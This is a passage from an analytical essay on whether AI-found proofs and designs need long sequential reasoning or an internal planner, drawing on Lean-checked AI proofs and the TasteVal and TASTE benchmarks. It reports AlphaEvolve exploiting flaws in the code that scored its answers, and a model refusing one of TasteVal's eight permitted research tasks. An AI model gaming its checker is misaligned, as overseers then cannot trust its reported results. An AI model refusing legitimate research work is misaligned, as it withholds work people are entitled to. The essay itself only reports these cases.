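
If long chains of sequential steps made answers valuable, the most valuable answers would come from problems designed to have the longest chains. Cryptographers have designed such problems. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a set time had passed. Buying more computers shouldn't help much, so they needed a calculation that parallel processors couldn't speed up.

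They chose repeated squaring. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a fixed number N, keeps only the remainder, and repeats this t times. With N = 253 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The key is 71, and as far as anyone knows, a solver with no further information has to do the squarings one at a time.

The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut, because she made N by multiplying two primes, here 11 and 23. She can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with 144, its remainder after division by 10 × 22 = 220. Since 144 = 128 + 16, she needs only the seventh and fourth remainders, and 36 × 9 = 324 leaves 71 when divided by 253. If t were a trillion, the reduced exponent would still be below 220, and she would need at most seven squarings and a few multiplications. Anyone can factor 253, but factoring a number hundreds of digits long is out of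 reach with known methods on ordinary computers.

In 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science set a puzzle of this kind for its 35th anniversary. *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a transcript of Ronald Rivest's 2019 talk, records that solvers had found the answer and that the laboratory had used it to open a time capsule. Rivest compared trying to speed up such a calculation to asking whether two women could have a baby in four and a half months. The number had no other use. An oracle that produced it would have carried out one of the longest chains of dependent steps ever set as a puzzle, without any search or planning.

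Valuable answers can also come from short chains of sequential steps. A chemist looking for the best liquid battery electrolyte among a million known compounds can run a million simulations at once and pick the compound with the highest score, provided the simulations are accurate.

### Which premises survive

The premise that valuable questions need search has the strongest support. Unless a heuristic leaves only one good move at each step, answering requires comparing candidates, and even two choices at each of 30 steps give about a billion sequences. But a good enough heuristic can make the search small, and much of the remaining search can run in parallel.

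Nobody has shown that designing a battery or proving a typical theorem is inherently sequential, meaning that it requires a long chain of steps that extra processors can't shorten much. Several steps in order often do better than many separate guesses, so a weaker form of the premise survives. An oracle that answers in one pass can't answer a question that does require a long chain. But even then, there is no reason to expect the system that answers it to be a planner, since squaring a number a trillion times takes a long chain of steps and no planning.

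Complexity theory does not support the premise that the oracle has to do the work itself. The number of dependent steps is the same whether a model writes them all in one answer or a program carries each result to the next call. For the inner planner, much therefore depends on how many choices a trained model leaves open at each step and on who compares them. Mathematics is the field where people can check the results most easily.

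## How long proofs were found in 2026

Mathematicians have an unusually good way to check proofs. They can rewrite a proof as code in Lean, a proof assistant that appeared in 2013. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that a tiny error can undermine a theorem that mathematicians already rely on, and that Lean reduces the need to check the same argument repeatedly by hand.

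*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has proposed for any proof that an AI system writes in Lean. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? If all four answers are satisfactory, the theorem is true, however the system found the proof. A written explanation published alongside the code can still be wrong. Torres also summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof.

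With a checker this reliable, AI companies could let their systems search for as long as they liked. They also described some of the searches. In the table, the unit distance entry comes from OpenAI (2026), the Euler and Navier–Stokes entries from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the entry on zeta zeros from Anthropic. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who led the work on the Riemann hypothesis, gave the dates for that result. A dash marks a missing figure.

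| Result | Agents | Time | Output tokens | What people did before the proof existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | One model | — | — | Set the problem |
| Bound on zeta zeros (August) | About 60 | A day and a half, after an earlier session | 31 million | Set the problem and sent encouragement |
| Euler equations (September) | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | — | Set the problem |
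| Navier–Stokes equations (September) | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | Moved agents between problems and pooled their findings |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | — | About six weeks | — | An expert chose the direction |

### One model working alone

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. In May, an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

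Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. It used tools that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew to prove that suitable systems exist, but the connection to this problem surprised those specialists. The proof gives some support to Ngo's side of the 2021 debate, because the model used its broad knowledge to find a step that geometers had missed for almost 80 years.

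OpenAI said this was a general-purpose model that it had neither trained specially for mathematics nor scaffolded to search through proof strategies. Most of the search must therefore have happened in the model's own reasoning, and OpenAI published an abridged version of the written part. Of the year's results, this one best fits the view that the search has to happen inside the oracle, as long as "inside" includes written reasoning.

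People still did some of the selection outside the model. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems, and the company announced the result on the most important one. It later measured how its models' success rate on that problem varied with the amount of computing used at answer time. Running a model several times and keeping a successful attempt is also a search, in which each complete answer is a candidate. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. According to the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, a formal version of 1.2 million lines followed in July, produced with human help.

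The result shows that one model can find a valuable proof without an outside program directing it. It leaves open whether a program could also have found the proof by giving the same model small pieces of the problem, since OpenAI did not report trying this.

### Dozens of agents

In July, a system of up to 64 agents settled a conjecture about graphs, or networks of points and lines, that had been open for 50 years. The agents were told to work without knowledge of the favoured approach. If each of 64 agents independently had a 90% chance of starting with that approach, about six would start elsewhere. The instruction made their attempts more varied without telling them which alternative to try. Meyerson and colleagues' voting scheme needed the same kind of variety.

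A month later, a team of about 60 agents running an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, improved a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the nontrivial zeros lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and the agents raised that figure to 67.2%.

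It did this by accident. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating other copies of Claude. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, tested claims numerically against known zeros, and refereed each other's work.

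The search took place outside any single agent, and a copy of the model, rather than a person or an ordinary program, directed it. Sumner mostly sent variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These messages contained no mathematics, but they affected the search because Claude was at first sceptical that it could make progress on so famous a problem. A system that decides for itself when to stop can stop too early, and a person who knows almost nothing about the subject can correct this.

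Much of the result came from combining existing work, including papers in which several mathematicians had made an older method work without assuming the hypothesis. Claude's own step was to treat the contributions from zeros on and off the line together in one space. Its agents then looked for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new, and proved it again from scratch. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and Lean accepted a formal version.

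If the agents had divided the 31 million tokens evenly, each would have written about half a million, or several long novels. No step in the published account required a longer chain than that, though one agent could have done much more than the rest.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September, OpenAI's system proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations have to grow without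 limit and still cancel almost exactly.

The effort began after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They later realised that the rumour concerned work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of a related problem. Even a partly mistaken rumour can help a searcher choose where to look.

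OpenAI's staff then made several choices that shaped the search:

- They gave separate groups of agents the versions of the problem that called for a proof and those that called for a disproof.
- They included easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and nearly 100 agents solved a version of it with no outside force.
- They took the Euler result as a sign that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
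- They encouraged different groups to explore different approaches. After some time, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

The group that solved the problem had received this last kind of guidance. Quanta Magazine likewise described 10,000 autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. This resembles how the engineers searched for an overheating current in batches of tests, except that each test was an agent doing mathematics for hours, and the summaries that informed the next round came partly from another AI system.

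OpenAI's figures also limit how long the chain of steps can have been. If 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens, each wrote about

130,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 13,000,000

tokens. Over 88 hours, or 316,800 seconds, this works out at about 41 tokens a second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed a century to produce the same amount of text.

A chain of dependent steps can pass between agents when one builds on another's message. This doesn't make the chain grow faster, because the second agent has to wait for the first to write its result. Only one of the 10,000 agents can extend a chain at a time, so the longest chain was unlikely to contain many more than 13 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the total. It could have been a few times longer if it ran through agents that wrote much faster than average. At 5,000 sequential steps for each pass through the network, 13 million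 tokens would still allow a chain of up to 65 billion steps.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, or one every 20 minutes. Between messages, an agent wrote about 48,000 tokens on average, much more than the few lines that Meyerson and colleagues passed between workers on the Towers of Hanoi. A lot of the search could therefore happen within each agent's own text, even though people and software controlled the search as a whole.

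These figures put an upper limit on the length of the chain the agents followed, but they don't show how long a chain the proof required. By the rule from the background section, the number of rounds is at most about work/p + depth, and here work/p alone is 13 million. As long as all 10,000 agents kept writing, the total would look the same whether the proof depended on a chain of 50,000 tokens or one of 5 million. If it needed only the shorter chain, an agent that happened to make every choice well could have found the proof in about 20 minutes at the average speed.

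The figures also don't show that one agent would have needed a century. Many of the agents probably repeated each other's work, and some spent their time on approaches that led nowhere. A fairer comparison would give the same problem to 100 agents for 100 times as long, with the same total number of tokens. OpenAI had no reason to run this comparison, especially as its executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

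### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude's failure in August suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was still out of reach. Anthropic did not expect the new techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a generalised version. Ngo had guessed in 2021 that solving the hypothesis would not require a dangerously agentic system.

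Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, without a readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes checking all 175,187 files, which he finished the next day. Every file compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. The Lean community certified the proof the same day.

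Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length Alpöge's account of his part in the proof. Alpöge says he steered himself and Claude toward combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was already new and surprising, and then guided them to the right analogous situation in the real problem. Claude then began to amaze him and, he says, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances that led to the proof runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

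One of his examples shows what Claude contributed. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument for that version counts zeros with multiplicity, meaning that a function can vanish several times at one point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with chains of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts.

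When X is a million, that means 1,000 lifts in a row, and X has no upper limit. The proof is finite, so it must cover chains of every length with one general argument. A long chain in the mathematics does not need an equally long chain of reasoning, just as one can prove a fact about all whole numbers without checking each one.

According to Alpöge, an expert's few early choices greatly narrowed the search, and the model then did most of the work, including some of the inventing. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reports that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. Quanta writer Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. But a single prompt can start thousands of agents, so using one shows only that people did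 not guide the search.

An attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis with a non-mathematician's encouragement failed in August, and one under an expert's direction succeeded in November. Human guidance may not explain the difference, because other things also changed. Alpöge could draw on OpenAI's October result, he may have had a stronger model, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he had not said how much of Anthropic's computing he used.

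In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the pseudonymous number theorist Persiflage (2026) wondered how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing, and supposed it was some of both. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof in a library of all possible books and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison wrongly suggested Alpöge had lacked agency, and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement.

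### The length of a proof

The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.5 million lines. *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, by the mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye (2026), reports that volunteers cut it by about a fifth over several days. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic working with Claude released an edition of 478,000 lines. After more than 2,000 further changes, the edition of 27 November had about 480,000 lines, and the number of definitions and theorems behind the final result had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thought that this work had stalled and that shortening the proof much more would take a bigger step. Rubinstein, who counts about 300,000 lines in the readable edition, also lists a compact edition that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

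The first proof found can therefore be far longer than necessary. An estimate of the problem's difficulty based on those 17.5 million lines would have proved badly wrong five days later. But the short proof was a rewriting of the long one, so it doesn't show that anyone could have found the short proof directly.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of serial depth, because a long proof can consist of many parts that don't depend on one another. In August, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. That is an average of one theorem every 32 seconds, so many copies must have worked in parallel unless a typical theorem took Claude less than half a minute.

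The work went onto a shared dependency graph. Anthropic describes each unit of the graph as a card stating one theorem, to which the system added a proof once it had accepted one. Stating theorems before proving them can considerably shorten the chain of steps that must happen in order. Suppose theorem C depends on B, and B depends on A. Once someone has written all three statements precisely, one agent can prove C assuming B while others prove B assuming A and A itself. The agents can all finish at about the same time, and Lean can check that their proofs fit together.

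This is the kind of outside chain that Christiano and Drexler hoped for, but Claude was formalising a proof that already existed. For a new theorem, someone has to think of useful intermediate statements before anyone can share out the work, and it may be impossible to find B until several attempts at C have failed.

A valuable answer in mathematics can be very short. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a milestone described in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. Roughly, it held that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas, is a nonzero constant, then other polynomials can reverse the process. A checker can multiply out the determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then confirm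 that two different inputs give the same output, which no formula could reverse. Neither check takes a long chain of steps, however hard it was to find the formulas.

### Brute force or ideas

The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching possible moves far more deeply than a person could. He reasons that the axioms already imply every theorem, so finding a proof means picking one route from an enormous number of branching arguments. In mathematics the search has to be wide as well as deep, and he thinks covering all the fields together takes an AI that has learned from the writings of each.

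To test the idea of width, Zador mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps connected two different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software did the sorting, partly from file names. The map covers only the finished proof, so it supports what he says about the range of knowledge involved but doesn't show how many other paths Claude tried.

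Judging by token counts, the comparison with Deep Blue seems to overstate the amount of search. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, so it got through 130 billion in about 20 minutes. The whole Navier–Stokes effort produced 130 billion tokens, and even a short attempt at an argument takes thousands of them. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that allows 13 million attempts. With ten plausible moves at each step, they could cover every argument of up to seven steps. Even if a heuristic narrowed each step to two moves, they would cover only about 1% of 30-step arguments, and the Navier–Stokes proof is surely much longer than that.

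The agents didn't have to search like this, since they could abandon a bad line early and build on each other's partial results. But they tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arguments, so the models' learned sense of what was worth trying must have ruled out most of the rest. Claude's 650 failed ideas in August are further evidence of this, because a brute-force program would have had to try vastly more. The agents' search was more like that of AlphaZero, whose trained network picks out the few moves worth exploring, than that of Deep Blue.

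Mathematicians' accounts of the ideas involved are also evidence against pure brute force. In March, Terence Tao had said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October he said that it was still beyond AI, and predicted further progress by humans and AIs together around 2050. Zador notes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof did not need a new type of mathematics. But Alpöge describes something close to a new connection between areas, in which theta lifts carried new ideas from a simplified setting over to the whole numbers.

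In his first look at the proof, included in Torres's digest, Tao found that it draws on much of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory with other fields, and on arithmetic geometry. Another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, told Quanta that the argument used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. These accounts and Zador's all describe breadth as important, but they differ on whether combining so many fields is a search or an idea. The people best able to judge were still working out what the proof does. One expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline read as if "an insane person" had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

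A new idea can also come from a search. Claude may have chosen √X after considering and rejecting other lengths, or it may have seen the answer at once. The first would give some support to those who expect a planner inside the oracle, while the second would support Ngo's view that deep enough knowledge can replace search. Claude's written reasoning from that moment could help settle this, but a final Lean proof can't, because it doesn't include rejected ideas.

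### Problems that did not fall

The published successes are weak evidence of how often such searches fail. AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. OpenAI's September effort used about 300 billion tokens in total, about 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Some of those tokens went to the Euler result, but the effort solved no Millennium problem besides Navier–Stokes.

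These failures may have occurred because the model's chains of reasoning were too short, because its heuristics left too many choices open, or because the statement was false or unprovable. Only controlled comparisons could separate these causes. For example, researchers could give one model a fixed number of tokens to use either on a single long answer or on many short ones, as they have done with school competition problems. Studying only the year's largest successes would hide these differences, because the available search was by definition enough in those cases.

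A wrong proof also harms nobody, and Lean can reject it within hours. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". All the results here could be definitely tested, and a search that could keep only its own best guess would have had much less to guide it.

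## Designs and plans, where answers are hard to check

A program that searches by calling an oracle many times must tell better answers from worse ones. Lean does this for proofs, but most designs and plans have no comparable checker, and the time needed to test one varies widely. The table gives rough times for three examples and the number of checks that fit into a year if each must finish before anyone can choose the next candidate.

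| Question | How to check an answer | Time per check | Longest chain of checks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster program | Run it and time it | 1 minute | 525,600 |
| An antibody that sticks to a given protein | Make it and measure the binding | 2 weeks | 26 |
| A plan for containing an epidemic | Carry it out | A year or more | 1 at most |

Extra laboratories can test more antibodies in each round, but they can't fit more than 26 rounds into the year.

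### Designs that software can score

A simple loop works well when a computer can score a design. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses such a loop to improve computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any version of the program. The system then repeats four steps.

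1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few others that scored well, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator scores the changed program, starting with easy tests so that bad versions drop out cheaply.
4. The database stores the new program with its score. It keeps good programs of several kinds, so that the search doesn't settle too early on small variations of one idea.

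Many copies of the model and the evaluator work at once, but the improvements still build on one another.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48, even when the entries are complex numbers. Saving one multiplication matters because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller ones, then divide each of those the same way. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be divided five times, so the count falls from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million). Anyone can confirm the method by multiplying out its formulas.

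Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. A scheduling rule it wrote for Google's data centres recovered 0.7% of their computing capacity.

Novikov and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Results were clearly worse when the model received the original program every time instead of the best ones so far. The model and the evaluator hadn't changed, so the gain came from building on earlier steps, which ordinary software had arranged. This is good evidence for the view that software outside the model can supply the chain of dependent steps. Results were also worse with only a smaller model, so learned knowledge mattered too. FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system with a similar loop and a weaker model, needed millions of proposals where AlphaEvolve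 needed thousands.

Later systems reduced the number further. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve in September 2025. It discards proposals that are too similar to earlier ones before testing them, and it found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after about 150 attempts. AI agents have also improved scientific software. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to modify working programs. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, with final scores based on hidden tests.

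Hidden tests are a sensible precaution, because a search will find anything that raises the score, including mistakes in the scoring. Terence Tao and three co-authors ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, and Tao reported that it was extremely good at finding exploits in the code that checked its answers. Some of its solutions were degenerate, and others passed only because the checker allowed small errors. A mathematician can usually spot this and tighten the checker, but an engineer who scores batteries in a simulator may not learn that the simulator was wrong until she builds the winning design.

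### Designs that need a laboratory

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise and stick to its targets, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Software can predict whether a new antibody will stick to its target, but the prediction is often wrong, so someone has to make the antibody and measure whether it sticks.

*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Chai Discovery, 2025) reports that the company's Chai-2 model designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets, without starting from a known antibody for the target. About 16% of the designs bound to their targets. The company put this at more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods, so a success now takes about six laboratory tests instead of more than 600. Laboratory results came less than two weeks after the designs. The model's learned knowledge replaced most of the laboratory search,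 which is the most expensive kind.

The successes were unevenly spread, though. Half of the targets got at least one antibody that stuck. If every design had had the same 16% chance, a set of 20 would have contained a success 97% of the time (1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97). So the designs must have worked often for some targets, perhaps a third of the time, and almost never for others. Ordering another 20 designs from the same model probably won't help much with a target in the second group. Meyerson and colleagues' voting scheme also couldn't correct a mistake that most attempts shared.

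Besides sticking to its target, a drug has to be safe, survive in the body and make patients better, and only trials in people can establish that.

Faster design therefore moves the delay into the laboratory. If AI raises the number of ideas from 10 a month to 15 but the laboratory can still test only 10, then after a year there are 60 untested ideas and no more results than before. The laboratory gains only if it gets better at choosing which ideas to test.

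### Choosing the next experiment

Choosing experiments is a sequential search, because each result changes which experiment is worth running next. The best measurements come from AI research, where an experiment is usually a training run and takes hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces eight new research tasks of this kind, including choosing training data, training language models, and making models resist prompts designed to trick them.

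Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two AI models to measure judgment separately from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words and drew conclusions from the result. The Coder, which was always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and ran one experiment at a time. The Researcher saw its score on one set of data, but its final score came from a separate hidden set.

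They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

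to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The uncertainty is wide (a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37), mostly because results varied so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, though leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and one by a human expert $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

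Doubling the multiplier halves the time a researcher needs on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that buying a second chip wouldn't have the same effect, since a longer run gives researchers more rounds in which to learn from results, while more chips only allow more experiments per round. Their tasks therefore have the same structure as the search for the overheating current, where twenty tests in sequence replaced a million run at once.

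TasteVal is relevant to whether the planner has to be inside the oracle. The Researcher works much like an oracle, writing descriptions that another system acts on. The rounds happen outside the Researcher, in a loop that a person or a program could run. But the model decides what to try next, and in TasteVal it did so more efficiently than the experts. Gillen and Barnett had warned that a person who only approves an oracle's suggestions is relaying its choices. On tasks like these, a person who often overruled Opus 5.5 would probably slow the research down.

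There are also signs of planning in the models' reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 in a setting where it had to keep working during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in, and listed conditions under which it would stop a run early. It used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain.

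Learned knowledge could also make some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 completed experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. The simplest baseline predicts that each score will equal the previous one. Even a perfect predictor would have some error because training is partly random. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and that minimum. A researcher who can predict a result well can skip that experiment and run one whose outcome is less certain instead.

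The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied when only the random starting point changed, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this variation. The models' work was also not very inventive. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours more than a limit on AI.

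All eight tasks come with a fast, accurate score, which most research doesn't have. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn took the score away on four tasks and told the Researcher only that its submission would be scored by an undisclosed method. On those tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but they are about the same size in proportion. Both models responded by making their own test sets, and scores on Opus 4.5's were often poor predictors of the real score.

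Choosing a question worth asking is a different skill from designing a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Readers can judge a study's design against existing standards straight away, but it may take years to learn whether its question was worth asking.

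### Plans that nobody can test beforehand

Strategic plans are even harder to check. A government can't run an epidemic twice to compare two plans for containing it, so it has to rely on a simulator, which depends on guesses about how people will behave. A plan works if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Starting from 1,000 infections, an average of 0.9 leads to about 120 new infections in the 20th round, while an average of 1.1 leads to about 6,700. A modest error about how many people will obey the rules is enough to make the simulator predict one result when the other would happen.

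Searching harder can make this worse. Suppose an oracle produces 1,000 equally good plans, and someone scores them in a simulator with random errors. The plan with the highest score will be the one with the largest error in its favor, about 3.2 times the typical error.

A research proposal is a small strategic plan, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models can judge such proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. For each pair, a model must say which proposal that researcher preferred.

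Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance, and no other model was distinguishable from chance.

The models made some elementary mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

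The low scores can't all be due to the models, because the experts hardly agreed with each other before their discussions. Across all comparisons, including the less confident ones, a second researcher shared the first one's preference only 53% of the time. Each expert also had just 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion.

The measure has a deeper problem, which is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which research was more useful. Anthropic, where two of the benchmark's three creators work, instead uses agreement with experts as the standard. If the experts share a mistaken preference, a model with better judgment would score badly. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators says it is easier to build tests for taste in research where results are easy to verify than for taste in research where they are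 hard to verify.

TasteVal and TASTE differ in several ways, but the contrast between their results fits this distinction. Models beat experts at choosing experiments when each result came back with a score, but did little better than guessing when they had only their own judgment. More reasoning before an answer didn't reliably help. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but it was the only one of the five models tested this way that improved both at comparing two proposals and at scoring them singly. These results cast doubt on the idea that a planner inside the oracle would produce good strategic plans. The planner would still have to score its candidates, and moving the search inside the oracle doesn't give it a better way to do so.

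Some plans can't be finished in advance, however good the planner's judgment is. The commenter who made this objection to Ngo's list in 2021 pointed to the enormous number of possible results a complete plan would have to cover, but he thought listing them would be the lesser problem. A surprising result often forces a scientist to rethink what she is studying, and a complete plan would have to include the new theory for every possible surprise. A plan to run the experiment, think about the result, and then decide avoids this, because the thinking happens only for the result that occurs. The commenter described a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan.

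His example was chess, where no oracle can tell a player at the start of a game which moves to make, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. Someone answered that a superhuman oracle might find openings that leave the opponent almost no choice. If each of the opponent's moves were 98% predictable, the oracle would get 40 in a row right about 45% of the time. This could work against an unsuspecting opponent, but a suspicious one can depart from the predicted moves by making an odd move early on. Strategic plans often involve rivals who have good reason to do the same.

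The commenter also doubted that an oracle could specify a new reasoner for its plan, since designing a working mind is very hard. But people can also reason as events unfold. Under an epidemic plan, officials can look at the hospital figures every Monday, ask the oracle about each option, and then decide whether to close schools. The argument rules out a single complete answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoner has to be a machine, unless the decisions come too fast for people or are too hard for them to understand.

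### Whether checking is easier than finding

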